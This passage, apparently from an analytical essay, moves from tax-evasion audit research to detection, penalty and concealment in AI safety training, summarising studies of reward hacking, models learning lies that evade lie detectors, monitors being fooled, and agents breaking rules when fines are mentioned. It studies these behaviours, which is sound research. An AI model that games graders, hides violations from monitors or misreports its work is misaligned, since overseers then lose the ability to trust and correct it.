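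Random audits implied that the top 0.01 per cent underpaid their tax by less than 0.05 per cent, but the IRS's ordinary audits point to a much higher figure. They covered about 17 per cent of the group each year, and auditors recommended an average of 967 million dollars a year in additional tax. That would be 1.2 per cent of the tax the group owed, even if everyone who wasn't audited had been honest.

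Guyton and colleagues found two kinds of evasion that random audits had mostly missed. The first was money in foreign accounts. From 2008 the United States made some foreign banks hand over records and offered taxpayers more lenient treatment if they came forward, which gave researchers lists of people who had probably been evading. Of the people who came forward about undeclared foreign accounts, 98 had earlier been audited at random, and the auditors had flagged fewer than five. This figure understates the auditors' success, because people caught by a random audit had less reason to come forward later. Still, almost 7 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent appeared on the lists, far more than the random audits had suggested.

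The second was income from partnerships and similar businesses, whose profits count as the owners' personal income. Auditors usually checked that an owner had copied the right figure from the company's return, but did not audit the company itself. They found that about 5 per cent of this income was unreported. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 such companies for 2003 and 2004, it found that 19.5 per cent was unreported. At the very top of the income distribution, about 45 per cent of reported income comes through such businesses.

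Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by adding a fixed cost of concealment to Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion. Suppose a hidden foreign company costs 50,000 dollars to set up and lowers the detection probability from 30 to 5 per cent, and a taxpayer who is caught pays twice the evaded tax. The company is worth its cost only to someone evading more than 100,000 dollars. If the detection probability started at 10 per cent, the threshold would be 500,000 dollars. Rich taxpayers evade larger amounts and face more audits, so they have the most reason to pay for concealment. As a result, the people who evade most are the least likely to have their evasion appear in the data.

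To correct for this, the researchers had to use assumptions in place of audit results. For foreign accounts in 2007, their main estimate assumes that 95 per cent of the 1,058 billion dollars of offshore wealth was hidden and that it earned a taxable return of 6 per cent, which gives about 60 billion dollars of unreported income. Their highest assumptions give 165 billion. For partnerships and similar businesses, the main estimate assumes 20 per cent of business profits went unreported at every level of income.

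| | Top 1 per cent's share of all unreported income | Unreported share of the top 1 per cent's income |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | 11.4% | 2.3% |
| Lowest assumptions | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| Main estimate | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| Highest assumptions | 44.2% | 14.9% |

These figures leave out the IRS's usual allowance for missed evasion. When the researchers include it, the hidden income at the top still matters, but the distribution is more uncertain because the allowance does not identify which taxpayers have the missing income. The estimated total changes much less than the distribution. With the allowance included, adding the two hidden kinds of evasion raises total unreported income by 11 to 29 per cent.

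Banks abroad later began reporting American customers' accounts to the IRS, which provided an outside check on part of the estimate. The data for 2015 to 2018 show that Americans held about $2 trillion in tax havens, roughly what the assumed $1.058 trillion would have become at 8 per cent annual growth. No similar check exists for partnerships, which the IRS last audited at random in 1982.

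## Detection, penalty and concealment cost in gradient-based safety training

AI developers also run a kind of inspection. They train a language model by having a *grader* score its responses and then adjusting the model towards those that scored well. The grader can be a person, a set of automatic tests or a second model. If the grader gives high scores to false answers or rigged programs, training produces more of them.

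### Training as a series of inspections

In each step of *reinforcement learning*, the model samples several responses to a task, the grader scores them, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's internal parameters. This makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm finds the change by computing a gradient, the direction in which a small adjustment to the parameters raises the average score fastest. A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible responses. A training run adjusts the policy hundreds or thousands of times.

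A violation here might be a lie or a program that tampers with its own tests. It earns g more than an honest response, minus a penalty F if the grader catches it. If the probability of detection is p, the average advantage of a violation is g − pF, as in Becker's condition. In an idealised version of training, the log-odds of violating grow at a rate proportional to this advantage, as they do in a population of evaders who copy whichever strategy seems to earn more.

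A grader that runs as a fixed program also keeps to its inspection rule, which human inspectors find hard to do. It checks the millionth response the same way as the first, even if it has found nothing for days. The developer is therefore in the position of an inspector who commits to a rule before the inspected party acts, unless the developer trains the auditor alongside the model.

### Evasion without a choice

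A model in training can learn to evade a grader without knowing that the grader exists or choosing to evade it, unlike a plant manager who knowingly dilutes a sample. Some of the model's responses happen to pass, and the training update makes those more common. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task: "No hidden agenda is required". The paper distinguishes reward hacking from scheming, which presupposes some strategy.

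The objection is right about the mechanism, so saying that training gives a model an "incentive" to hide violations can mean only that the updates make hidden violations more likely. Becker's condition still applies under this reading because it compares average payoffs and doesn't depend on what the evader thinks.

Penalties work differently in gradient-based training, where nobody chooses whether to comply. A fine can deter a manager even if nobody has yet paid it, but a training update responds only to the scores the grader gave to responses the model produced, so a penalty for a violation that never comes up has no effect on the update. A manager can also plan how to hide a violation before trying it, whereas training can reinforce a concealed violation only after the model has produced one.

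### What concealment costs under a KL penalty

Many training methods penalize the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. This KL penalty is β times the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)) over the responses the model now gives, where π(y) is the current probability of a response y and π0(y) is its probability under the reference model. Developers use it mainly to keep the text fluent and to stop the model from settling on a few odd responses that mistakenly receive high scores.

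Training then aims for the policy with the highest average reward after this charge. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) must be the same for every response, where r(y) is its average reward. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory in the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

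The formula also gives a counterpart to concealment cost. If the grader never catches a concealed violation, such violations end up more common than honest responses when

g > β × ln(π0(honest)/π0(concealed))

The right-hand side is the extra KL penalty for a policy that always conceals, compared with one that is always honest. It increases with β and is larger when concealed violations were rarer relative to honest responses at the start of training.

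For example, suppose that before training 90 per cent of responses are honest, 9.9 per cent are open violations and 0.1 per cent are concealed violations. The reward is 1 for an honest response, 2 for an undetected violation and −1 for a caught one, so g = 1 and F = 3. The grader catches half of the open violations and none of the concealed ones. Honest responses are 900 times as common as concealed violations, so the concealment cost is β × ln 900, or 6.8β.

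| β | Concealment cost | Honest | Open violations | Concealed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 4% | under 0.01% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 85% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3.40 | 95% | 4% | 0.8% |

The change is abrupt because β appears inside an exponential. A strong KL penalty also makes open violations harder to train away, since it penalizes every change to the policy, including good ones. It penalizes a rare correct solution as much as an equally rare lie, so a developer who wants the model to become more capable has a reason to keep β low.

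Unlike the plant's spending on hidden pipes, this cost depends on a reference model that the developer can change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. In theory, k rounds of training with such resets have the same result as one round with β divided by k. In the example, a second round at β = 0.2 would therefore raise concealed violations from 14 to 96 per cent. In experiments, resets and a lower β led to similar scores from the grader, but true performance was considerably better with resets. The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the path training takes can also affect the result.

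*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism. Maximising average reward pushes training towards the highest-scoring outcome, and a KL penalty only counteracts that push, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

### What a larger penalty can do

The penalty F enters the formula only through violations that the grader sometimes catches. If F rises from 3 to 30 in the example with β = 0.2, open violations disappear. Their probability goes to honest responses and concealed violations in the same proportions as before, so concealed violations rise slightly, from 14.0 to 14.2 per cent. No penalty, however large, makes a violation that the grader never catches less likely relative to an honest response.

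Even if concealed violations earned only the same reward as honest responses, training would not remove them. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference model. A model that started with one concealed violation for every 900 honest responses would still have that ratio after training.

Most violations are caught only some of the time. In an example with β = 0.2, two kinds of violation are equally common at the start, but one is caught half the time and the other a tenth of the time.

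| Penalty | Average detection probability | Violations per honest response, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 34% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% |

In general, a small increase in F lowers the average detection probability of the remaining violations by the variance of p among them, divided by β, per unit of F. Violations never become more common relative to honest responses, but those that remain are harder to find, so a count of caught violations would overestimate the improvement. The same was true in the plant model, although there each plant paid for its own concealment, whereas here the penalty filters the violations the model already produces.

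### When rescaling the rewards changes nothing

A common training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), makes the size of the penalty matter even less. It samples a group of responses to the same task and converts each score into an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group average)/group standard deviation

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by ten, so the advantages stay the same. If the KL penalty is a separate term, as it often is, the rescaling doesn't affect training. Without the division by the standard deviation, the rescaling would have the same effect as dividing β by ten.

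Increasing only the penalty is different because it changes the gaps between scores. The table uses the rewards from the earlier example and groups of eight.

| Responses in the group | Penalty | Honest | Undetected violation | Caught violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 honest, 2 caught | 3 | 0.58 | – | −1.73 |
| 6 honest, 2 caught | 30 | 0.58 | – | −1.73 |
| 5 honest, 1 undetected, 2 caught | 3 | 0.38 | 1.39 | −1.64 |
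| 5 honest, 1 undetected, 2 caught | 30 | 0.56 | 0.64 | −1.73 |
| 7 honest, 1 undetected | Any | −0.38 | 2.65 | – |

When a group contains only honest responses and caught violations, a penalty of 30 has the same effect as a penalty of 3. If the group also contains an undetected violation, the heavier penalty shrinks that violation's lead over an honest response from about 1 to 0.08, but the violation still scores higher. Once the caught violations have disappeared, the undetected one scores far above the honest responses, which become less likely. The standard deviation in that group is only 0.33, so the gain of 1 counts as about 3 against a separate KL penalty, as if β had fallen by two thirds.

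### Responses that training never samples

A concealed violation can be highly profitable under the formula and still never appear in a real training run. If its starting probability is 0.1 per cent, a run that samples 150,000 responses will produce about 150 violations, which updates can reinforce. If its starting probability is one in ten million, the chance of seeing one is about 1.5 per cent, assuming that training on other responses does not make it more likely. The optimum has the same form in both cases, but only the first run is likely to get near it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference model can never gain any.

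Exploration is therefore a second barrier to evasion, separate from the KL penalty. Economic models rarely include such a barrier because they assume that evaders know their options.

Khalifa and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. In their Countdown-Code task, a model has to use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and can edit both. Passing the test earns the reward. The researchers also check whether the arithmetic is correct, so they know the true rate of cheating.

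Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two began to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of these examples contained cheating that nobody had asked for, and they were kept because they passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, now reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B still did not begin to cheat.

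The formula suggests why a few examples can matter so much. With β = 0.1, the penalty for making a response as common as the honest one is 1.38 if the response starts at one in a million, but only 0.44 if it starts at 1.2 per cent. If cheating gains 1, the gain would exceed the penalty only in the second case. These starting probabilities are illustrative, because the models' cheating rates before reinforcement learning were just close to zero.

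In another experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Cheating generally took hold earlier at 10 or 20 per cent than at 5 per cent.

A rare violation is also easy to miss beforehand. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no cheating in 160 attempts at programming tasks when the instructions said only that the model could not edit the tests. A sample of 4,000 attempts under similarly neutral instructions contained 37 cases. At that rate, 160 attempts would contain none about 23 per cent of the time. When the instructions said the shortcut was acceptable, the model used it in about 22 per cent of attempts.

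### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, directly tested whether detection during training produces honesty or concealment. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

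The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer the lie because they do not recognise it, while expensive ones recognise it and reject it. The developer uses 5 per cent of the examples to build a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The detector screens the rest and sends suspicious answers to the expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They simulated the reviewers' choices with a standard formula in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is

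exp(reward of A)/(exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on these choices using two methods, GRPO and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For GRPO, they first trained a *reward model* to predict the reviewers' preferences. The model being trained then produced eight new answers to each question, and the reward model scored them. DPO adjusts the model using the fixed pairs of answers, without sampling new ones. A separate model labelled whether the final answers were true, matching human labels 91 per cent of the time.

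With GRPO, over 85 per cent of answers were lies when the detection rate was below roughly 70 to 75 per cent, and most were honest when it was above about 90 per cent. With DPO, under 25 per cent of answers were lies at realistic detection rates, and this share rose gradually as detection got worse. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models more closely.

| Method | Detection rate during training | Share of answers that were lies |
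|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Becker's condition predicts honesty at much lower detection rates. A lie that the detector catches with probability d earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

on average, which is more than the 1 for a true answer only if d is below one third. The simulated reviewers would prefer the average lie to the truth more than half the time only if d was below about 38 per cent. At 57 per cent, an average lie earns 0.29, and yet training made nearly every answer a lie.

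Training probably favoured lies that the detector misses. The detection rate applies to the lies in the dataset, but the model could produce different ones. If the detector catches only 5 per cent of those, each earns 1.85 on average. This is an inference from the gap between 33 and 70 per cent, but other results support it. Nearly all the lies from the model trained at 57 per cent got past the detector used in its training. The detector still scored many of them as more suspicious than true answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught more of them, with more false positives.

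The strength of the KL penalty, β, also had roughly the effect the formula predicts. At a detection rate of about 70 per cent, GRPO produced undetected lies around 90 per cent of the time when β was below 0.05, and the share of lies approached zero as β increased. At about 90 per cent detection, β mattered much less. With DPO at that rate, lies stayed below 10 per cent whatever the value of β.

In theory, GRPO and DPO have the same optimum, so the formula alone cannot explain why their results differed so much. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and scores each one, which helps the model separate lies that evade detection from lies that are caught. DPO uses one true and one false answer per question, which provides little information about what distinguishes the two kinds of lie.

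### Two kinds of accuracy

The correlation between signal and true conduct corresponds to the grader's accuracy, but the experiment had two graders. A more accurate lie detector made the model more honest, while a more accurate reward model made it less honest at a given detection rate, because the reward model predicted the reviewers' choices, including their mistakes.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with a stronger reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of the reviewers' choices. At a detection rate of 88 per cent, it recognised about 35 per cent of undetected lies as undetected, and about a quarter of the trained model's answers were lies. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, these figures rose to about 55 per cent and 90 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubted that the reward model's improvement could explain such a large increase in lying. The exponential in the formula may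 be the reason, since at β = 0.1 a change of 0.5 in the average reward multiplies the odds of lying by about 150.

These results are hard to extrapolate to larger models. Cundy and Gleave found that lie detectors became slightly more accurate as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but larger reward models would probably need fewer examples to learn which lies the detectors miss. Training runs at three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, showed no clear trend. The threshold of 70 to 75 per cent may not apply elsewhere, because the study used one dataset, simulated reviewers and a starting model that had already been trained to be honest.

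False positives can also weaken this kind of training. In the main experiment, expensive reviewers corrected them, so a true answer never lost reward. In a cheaper version without review, every flagged answer received −1, and lies became more common again when the detection rate rose above 90 per cent and false positives became frequent. This result is preliminary. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalties on true answers gave the reward model more information about the detector.

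A developer could review answers at random instead of using a detector. Suppose lies make up a tenth of 120,000 answers and the developer can afford 18,000 expensive reviews. On Cundy and Gleave's formula, random reviews catch 15 per cent of lies, so a lie earns 1.55 on average, more than the truth. If the developer instead uses the same number of reviews to build a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and to check the answers it flags, a lie's average reward falls to −0.4. However, the chance of a random review does not depend on how a lie is worded, so if the reviewers always recognise lies, the model cannot conceal them from random checks. The detector achieves the same average detection rate at a much lower cost, but only while the model's lies resemble the ones it can catch.

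### Penalties that reduced cheating on code

In two sets of experiments from 2026, penalties during training reduced violations. Khalifa and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B, which had cheated most after seeing the contaminated examples, and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever it cheated. Detection was exact because the model could cheat only by making a forbidden change to a file, and comparing the files revealed every case. Cheating fell below 20 per cent, and larger penalties worked better. The share of problems the model really solved recovered and kept improving.

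Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked even better. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 per cent of problems. In the formula, this raises concealment cost because cheating starts out rarer, but someone has to recognise the bad examples. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model solved far fewer problems, and none under the stricter wording.

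Jiang and colleagues used a less certain detector, HackTrace, which monitors a model's internal activity while it writes code and scores how likely the model is to be cheating, from 0 to 1. They trained HackTrace on 133,009 labelled attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and kept another 40,552 for testing. In reinforcement learning, a solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the monitor's score. The model could not edit the tests, but it could cheat by writing code that fitted the test cases without solving the problem.

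Without a penalty, 82 to 91 per cent of passing solutions relied on cheating. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1 and 5 per cent, and honest passes rose from 5–8 per cent of attempts to 27–32 per cent. The next table uses runs with one version of the monitor. Some of the problems in those runs had wrong tests that no honest solution could pass.

| λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
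|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

A penalty of 0.5 did nothing here, although a similar penalty worked well in Countdown-Code. The difference may lie in how often honesty paid. If an honest attempt passes with probability s, it earns s on average, while a caught cheat earns 1 − F. Cheating therefore stops paying when

F > 1 − s

In Countdown-Code, a model trained on clean examples solved about 78 per cent of problems, so a penalty just above 0.22 would be enough on average. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, s was about 0.3 even with strong penalties, so F had to exceed 0.7. The monitor gave cheating solutions an average score of about 0.9, so F was about 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and 0.9 at λ = 1. With longer training at λ = 1, cheating fell to zero. This explanation is incomplete, because a different monitor imposed a smaller penalty at λ = 0.5 but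 left less cheating (53 per cent). Jiang and colleagues could not explain that result.

Once the penalty was large enough, increasing it further had little effect. With correct tests, raising λ from 2 to 10 increased cheating slightly with one version of the monitor and reduced it slightly with another. This fits the argument about normalised advantages, since a caught cheat already ranked below an honest failure at λ = 2.

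Detection was again very good. The later of the two detector versions caught 92 per cent of all cheating attempts in separate test data while falsely flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. It caught every cheating solution that passed tests the model could not edit, which was the situation used for training. It remained accurate as the model changed. Late in training, with correct tests, it still scored a cheating solution above an honest one 94 per cent of the time, though this estimate rests on only 36 cheating solutions.

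A simpler detector that used only the text of the code initially rated a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest one 96 per cent of the time. After 240 steps of training against it with λ = 10, it did so only 14 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent of passing solutions cheated. HackTrace's monitor, which was not used in that run, flagged 96 per cent of the cheating solutions. High accuracy before training is therefore not enough if the model can learn to write solutions that the detector misjudges.

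Heavy penalties also magnified the effect of false positives. With λ = 10, one rival monitor's penalties on honest passing solutions averaged 2 points late in training, twice the reward for passing. In ten runs that continued to step 360, the share of attempts with no solution rose to 90 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under HackTrace. Becker's condition does not account for this form of compliance, and a developer who measured only cheating would have thought the training had succeeded. After the researchers retrained the rival monitor on more complete labels, the problem did not recur.

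Neither study tested evasion as thoroughly as Cundy and Gleave did. Khalifa and colleagues tested only open cheating in a single response, and Jiang and colleagues did not try attacks designed to defeat their monitor.

### How close the counterparts are

| Quantity | Counterpart in training | How close | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Share of responses checked, times the grader's detection rate | Close, if measured on the responses the model now produces | Lies fell sharply as detection improved in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs |
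| Penalty size | Reward lost when the grader catches a violation | Partial: it cannot act on violations that always pass, and normalisation limits the effect of further increases | Jiang and colleagues found little effect at λ = 0.5, a large one by λ = 2 and no consistent gain beyond that |
| Concealment cost | β × ln(starting probability of honest responses/starting probability of concealed violations) | Partial: exact at the optimum, but training may never sample the concealed violation | A higher β reduced lying for Cundy and Gleave; a few cheating examples led to widespread cheating for Khalifa and colleagues |
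| Correlation between signal and true conduct | Accuracy of the grader | Close, but training can change it, and an accurate copy of a flawed grader makes matters worse | The text-based detector failed during training for Jiang and colleagues; a stronger reward model led to more lies for Cundy and Gleave |

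## Auditors that adapt and sanctions that models read about

A developer can train an auditor alongside the model instead of using a fixed grader. The auditor then adjusts how often it checks based on what it has been finding, as a human inspector does. A developer can also describe inspections and penalties in a model's instructions, so the model can take them into account before it answers.

A training update changes the probabilities of a model's responses whether or not the prompt mentions an inspection. A stated sanction doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works only if the model reads it and takes it into account.

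### A solver and an auditor trained together

A model can learn to produce violations that a fixed detector misjudges, which is the reason to train an auditor. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a *solver*, which answers a question, together with an *auditor*, which decides whether to challenge the answer.

Their theory is a version of the two-by-two inspection game in which a challenge always exposes a bad answer. The solver gains g from a bad answer and loses F if the auditor challenges it. The auditor earns B for challenging a bad answer, pays k for every challenge, and loses a further e if the answer was good. In the mixed equilibrium, the audit frequency q and the share of bad answers v are

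q = g/F and v = (k + e)/(B + e)

As in Tsebelis's paradox, a larger penalty F reduces only the auditing. A larger reward B for catching bad answers makes them rarer.

A developer who sets all the rewards can place this equilibrium anywhere, but training may not reach it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the two models do not in general converge to the equilibrium, much as inspection and violation rates can cycle without settling. The models may also be unable to produce the required probabilities.

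The developer would prefer a different outcome, in which every answer is good and the auditor never has to challenge one. This outcome is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from a bad answer. Agarwal and colleagues propose to stay near it by changing the rewards during training. Each update moves the models only a little, so a controller can alter the rewards before the solver drifts far.

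They tried this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. The solver writes code or abstains, and the auditor writes a single test that the code should fail, or abstains. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor on it, and measures the results on separate problems. It favours sets that have recently done well but keeps trying the others. The developer gets 1 for correct code that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for wrong code that it catches, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for correct code that it wrongly challenges, and −1 for wrong code that it misses.

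Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong solution a hallucination, and count wrong solutions as a share of all samples, including abstentions.

| Training | Wrong solutions at the end |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, several outcomes | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate was 61.9 per cent at the start, so only the changing rewards made much difference. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong solutions to 56.75 per cent, about a third fewer than the 84 per cent for the solver trained with the fixed right-or-wrong reward.

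Part of the improvement came from answering less. On LiveCodeBench, the solver was right more often when it attempted a problem, but it abstained much more and solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained on the fixed right-or-wrong reward. By the developer's measure of value, it did worse than that solver, the solver trained alone and the untrained model. This may be partly because, under this measure, wrong code is worth more than an abstention if the auditor catches it at least 73 per cent of the time, so a solver can be penalised for declining a problem it would have got wrong. In another run, a solver trained alone and rewarded for abstaining ended up abstaining from almost everything.

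Agarwal and colleagues argue that changing rewards worked because it preserved both deterrence and the auditor's reason to check. Their main results don't show how often the auditor challenged code over the course of training, so they don't test this explanation directly. Each method also had only one training run. The controller's final estimates ranked the fixed set of detailed rewards among the better of its eight options, yet training on that set alone went badly throughout. This fits the idea that the best rewards change as the models do, but luck could also explain it.

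The method depends on someone knowing which answers are correct. Here the benchmarks' own tests established which code was correct, and the controller used them to judge its choices. For questions without such tests, errors in the developer's judgement would affect the rewards of both models.

### Frequent audits at a fixed expected fine

A developer can also keep auditing from fading by setting its frequency in advance, like an inspector who can commit to a strategy. Wang, Du and colleagues did this in training runs with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026).

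They borrow the economists' term *rent* for reward that a model has not earned. A small *proxy* reward model scores every response during training, and two larger ones provide a *gold* score that stands for true quality. With both scores on the same scale,

rent = proxy score − gold score

The *capture index* is the share of the rise in proxy score that the gold score does not match. If training raises the proxy score by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. Without audits, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the pair of models.

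The models learned different behaviours depending on what their proxy rewarded too highly. Neither proxy could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of answers about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, up from 83 to 95 per cent. The other gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained on it invented much less but left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look the answer up. Agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion earned no extra proxy reward, and its frequency did not clearly change. This matches the formula for training under a KL penalty, in which responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions.

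Each audit replaced a randomly chosen response's proxy score with its gold score and fined any rent above a tolerance. Wang and colleagues varied the audit frequency p but kept the expected fine rate pF at 1. They measured quality by how often two separate models preferred the trained model's response to the one it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Share of responses audited | Fine rate | Capture index | Trained model preferred |
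|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.41 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.20 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.21 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.11 | 71.4% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.37 | 68.0% |

Rare, severe audits halved the capture index, so the model collected less unearned reward. But its responses hardly improved, and the gold score was almost the same as without audits. With the expected fine held constant, making audits ten times as frequent raised the preference rate by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.5).

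If only the expected fine, pF, mattered, audit frequency would have made no difference. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. The algorithm did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a rare, huge fine produced an extreme negative advantage, as low as −28.7 when 2 per cent of responses were audited and −7.5 when 20 per cent were. A few fined responses then dominated an update.

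Becker's arithmetic may account for some of it too, because an audited response loses its rent as well as paying the fine. If true quality stays the same, one more unit of rent above the tolerance changes the average reward by

1 − p − pF

which is −p when pF = 1. Extra rent therefore costs the model 0.02 per unit with the rarest audits and 0.2 with the most frequent. Both figures are small beside the gain of 1 without audits, but the regimes were not quite equal in the deterrence they offered. The run with audits and no fines shows that replacing the score had a small effect at a frequency of 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not repeat that check at 20 per cent.

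They also tried a targeted audit, which checked a response whenever the proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. The capture index fell to 0.05 and the preference rate rose to 73.1 per cent, though the rule audited 8.2 per cent of responses instead of the intended 5. The excess of responses just below the threshold was 3.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. This looks like the bunching of Spanish firms below the large-taxpayer threshold, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

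The audit experiments used a single pair of Qwen models, and the inspector never learned or adapted. The results are therefore evidence about a committed inspector, and they don't show whether an inspector that was also being trained would have kept auditing as often.

### Telling a model about a fine

A fine described in a prompt costs the model nothing and at most represents a loss to someone else, such as the company that uses the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether such descriptions change behaviour.

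Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to find good value. An employee asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week. The instructions also included a regulation on certified suppliers, worded in one of three ways: it required using them, it was mentioned only as existing, or it was explicitly optional. The instructions mentioned either no penalty or a fine of $2,400 ("unlikely but possible"), $4,800 ("possible") or $7,200 ("likely").

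Choosing a certified supplier counted as compliance. Averaging the published results over the twelve models gives the following rates.

| Wording | No fine mentioned | $2,400, unlikely | $4,800, possible | $7,200, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

On average, a small, unlikely fine lowered compliance when the rule sounded binding and raised it when the rule sounded optional, but the models differed widely. Under the "required" wording, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100. Okamoto and colleagues write in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but their detailed results do not support this.

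They explain the fall by analogy with a study of Israeli day-care centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. One result for Gemini supports this explanation. With the neutral wording and the middle penalty, the model complied 64 per cent of the time when the text called the payment a "fine" and 28 per cent when it was a "charge".

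A simpler explanation is that the small fine made breaking the law look less serious. A model told only that the law requires something may respond as if a violation were serious. According to the extra sentence, the fine is no more than the $2,400 saved by using the cheapest supplier and detection is unlikely, so a violation is worthwhile under Becker's condition. Where the rule was optional, the same sentence introduced a fine where none would be expected, and compliance rose in ten of the twelve models, though in some by only a few points.

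The experiment cannot establish whether the certainty or the severity of punishment mattered more, because the two always rose together. News of an actual penalty had a strong effect. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 per cent to 92 per cent when the employee added that another office had just been caught. That message also mentioned a fine of $4,800, so it raised both certainty and severity.

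Raising the gain from violating had at least as strong an effect in the other direction. When the employee said the order was urgent, the certified suppliers were too slow, so complying meant failing the employee as well as spending more. Under the neutral wording with the small fine, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time in this case.

Most of these violations were open. In 96 per cent of the 6,743 that the researchers classified, the model's reply mentioned the rule or its enforcement. In the rest, the model recommended an uncertified supplier without mentioning either. The models had little reason to hide anything, since the employee could see which suppliers had certificates.

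Each combination of model, wording and fine had at most 25 usable trials, so a single figure has a margin of roughly 10 points either way. Okamoto and colleagues excluded replies that named no supplier, up to 12.7 per cent for one model. The main comparisons all concern one type of purchase and one regulation.

### Telling a model that a human will check

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, announced an inspection without mentioning any penalty. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, including one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In half of the attempts, they added that a human auditor would review every change to the files. A model cheated if it edited the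 tests or wrote code that passed the contradictory one.

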